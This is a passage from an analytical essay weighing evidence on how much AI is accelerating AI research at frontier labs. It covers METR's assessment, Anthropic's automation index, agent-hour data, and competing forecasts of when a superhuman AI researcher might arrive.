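*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. One possible factor is a change in how companies train models. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they can't easily account for a further doubling after it.

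Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that competitors wouldn't see it. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the figure is right.

Anthropic's own statements are close to METR's estimate. In August its public report said that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed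 little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

### What a doubled pace implies

A doubled pace shows how much AI helps now. It doesn't mean the loop strength is 2, because loop strength depends on how much more the next improvement will help. If AI doubled the speed of progress and then stopped becoming more useful, progress would slow down again as the easy improvements ran out.

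Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's figure to estimate how much researchers have sped up. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) If software and training compute contribute equally to progress and only software speeds up, software progress must become three times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

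If labour and experiments have equal weight in software research, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. After several months at the higher pace, the remaining improvements are also harder to find, which raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. If labour has a weight of one third, as in the earlier cost estimate, it has to speed up by the cube of the factor, or 8 to 27 times, even before accounting for improvements becoming harder to find.

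A tenfold speed-up is surprisingly close to the twelvefold one that staff report. But Cotra's figure is as uncertain as METR's. If the true pace were 1.3, software would have to go only 1.6 times as fast and researchers only about 2.6 times as fast.

Cotra's numbers can also be used in the 15% test. If labour speeds up tenfold and has a weight of one half, research effort becomes about 3.2 times as large. If that increase was spread evenly over 16 points of the index, research effort grew by 7% a point, less than half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. But if nearly all of it came with the latest 7 points, research effort grew by 16% a point over that stretch, and the loop has recently been above the threshold. METR's finding that AI mattered less in late 2025 than it does now suggests that the gains came late.

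### Shares of work, hours and computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how far the company has automated its own AI research. Epoch AI's scale for measuring such automation runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

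By August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the research work in this sense, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration with AI or higher, and none had reached level 5.

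Anthropic measured this 26% only in its own model development, whereas the 13% threshold is for automation in every sector at once. The 26% therefore does not show that growth must explode.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure f, the automation share for software research, because work records show how often a task comes up, not how much it matters. Choosing the next model's architecture might take up only a few lines of a chat but matter more than a thousand bug fixes. Tasks that AI leads also still use some human labour for supervision, and tasks on which it collaborates use some AI labour, so f could be above or below 26%. Having one Claude model grade another's work adds uncertainty.

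OpenAI's best-known figure is a hundredfold rise in six months in the share of its research compute used for internal coding, but the figure doesn't include the share itself. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.02% to 2% would fit the figure and hardly matter for the feedback loop. A rise from 0.5% to 50% would also fit, and would mean that the company had reorganised its research around agents.

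Hours are easier to picture, but they are no better as an estimate of f. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that across the whole company in August, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, counting only interactive sessions. If an agent's hour costs $5 and an employee's $100, those six hours make up only 23% of the labour bill.

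The same study suggests that the agents are limited by how much of their output people can read. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff increasingly build tools to keep track of the agents. This limit looks like one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links. People have so far partly got round it by reading less, and it isn't known how much this lowers quality.

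### What would measure the automation share

Spending would come closest, because each input's share of the research budget can serve as its weight, as in the estimate of r. If a company spends 30% of that budget on staff, 10% on computing power for AI agents and 60% on experiments, agents have a weight of 10% in total research effort. Staff and agents are the inputs that do researchers' work, and agents make up 25% of their combined weight. The 25% corresponds to f. No AI company publishes this breakdown.

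It would also give a second estimate of the loop. Older studies of the trade-off between training and running costs imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as 15–30% more AI researchers of the old kind. Multiplying this by agents' share of the budget gives the increase in research effort. At a share of 10%, one point adds 1.5–3% to effort, far below the required 15%. Even at the 30% figure, agents would need about half the budget for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the 15–30% range combines two studies of different tasks and older models, so newer tests could change the answer a lot.

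Randomised trials could avoid these assumptions. A company could give comparable teams different models and the same computing power, then measure each team's progress. The effect of a one-point difference between models would be hard to detect, but with models six points apart, the threshold corresponds to 2.5 times as much research, which even a small trial might reveal. To study bottlenecks more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

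All of this needs a reliable measure of capability, and that is becoming a problem too. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress. But Naam concludes from Cunningham and colleagues' model that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration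 in the data available in September.

A gap of 5 to 10 times means that each point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. This is much lower than the 9% estimate, but it is consistent with the inputs. The spending calculation gives the same range if agents take 10% of the budget, and the upper end matches a fourfold speed-up of staff who have a third of the weight.

METR's assessment came out five weeks later and is the main evidence against Naam's estimate. If software progress at Anthropic is three times as fast, research effort must have at least tripled. At 1.5–3% a point, tripling it would take 36 to 71 points, but only 16 separate the Claude models of February 2025 and mid-2026. At the lower figure of 1.3, however, software progress needs to be only 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 15 points at 3% each. Naam's estimate could therefore still be right if METR's is much too high.

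It could also hold if the extra effort came from running more agents instead of better ones. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how quickly a company can move computing power to agents. A company can do this only until its chips run out, so some of the acceleration could be a one-time gain. But agents had to become good enough to be worth giving the chips to, and that part of the gain does come from the feedback loop. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data.

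### The AI Futures Project's case for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, draws the opposite conclusion. It had already been moving its forecast dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

METR's report moved the forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, by crediting it with 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9. This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance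 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
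| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method has the advantage of not assuming that progress speeds up any further, so the forecast doesn't depend on an explosion already being under way. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company and some rely on the staff reports that METR considers weak evidence. The rise from 1% to 26% of tasks in six months is also little guide to progress on the last few per cent, which matter most according to Jones and Tonetti.

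The measurement also calls for caution on statistical grounds. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-times or greater acceleration by November below 4%. When a noisy measurement is that far from the forecast, the true value is probably somewhere between the two. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24, which is what Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. The runs kept in the full model are also its most extreme. When Lifland and colleagues also require that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moves later.

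They could answer that METR's conclusion doesn't depend only on the published index, since the evidence METR found most informative is in the redacted part. Mowshowitz adds that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, so METR's number wasn't an isolated result.

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, superintelligence may not follow quickly. The group cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives about a year later, but the model assumes that software alone can produce a singularity, and the estimates of r don't settle whether it can.
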